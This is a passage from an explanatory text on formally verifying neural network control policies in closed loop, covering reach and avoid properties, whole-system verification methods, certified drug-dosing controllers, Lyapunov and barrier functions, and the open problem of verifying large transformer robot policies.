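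A run may fail even if every decision in it passes its check, because small errors can add up over time. To prove that a policy succeeds, the verifier has to include the system the policy controls. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines two properties for a given set of starting states. The *reach* property holds if every run gets to the goal within $T$ steps, and the *avoid* property holds if no run enters an unsafe state. Both have to hold for every disturbance within stated limits.

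Of these properties, reach is the closest to correctness as defined earlier. A robot that never moves can satisfy the avoid property. A proof of both properties would cover infinitely many starting states, but only for the assumed equations of motion and the chosen number of steps.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues wrote that the best verifiers still couldn't handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. Methods that track ranges of states from step to step become too imprecise, and methods that encode the whole problem exactly become too slow. Their method represents the policy and the system's motion over all the steps as one network. This preserves the connections between steps that are lost when ranges are tracked separately, and lets the verifier split cases in either the policy or the motion. The method improved significantly on earlier verifiers.

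Another approach, which *Vancomycert* (2026) applies to a controller that sets drug doses, combines a small check on the network with a conventional proof. A verifier proves that the network has a manageable property, and a formal proof then shows that the system is safe with any network that has that property.

Control engineers have long used a similar idea. A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that falls as a system approaches its target, much like the list in the Gripper proof, and a *barrier function* marks a boundary that the system can't cross. If another network learns such a function from data, someone has to verify that network too.

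Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because their decisions depend on what happened earlier in the run. Marzari and colleagues list these policies and transformers, the type of network behind most VLA policies, among the open problems. Proving that π0.5 will put the bowl on the plate would require a verifier that can handle a transformer with billions of parameters, an accurate model of contact between the gripper and the bowl, and a mathematical definition of which camera images show a bowl on a table.
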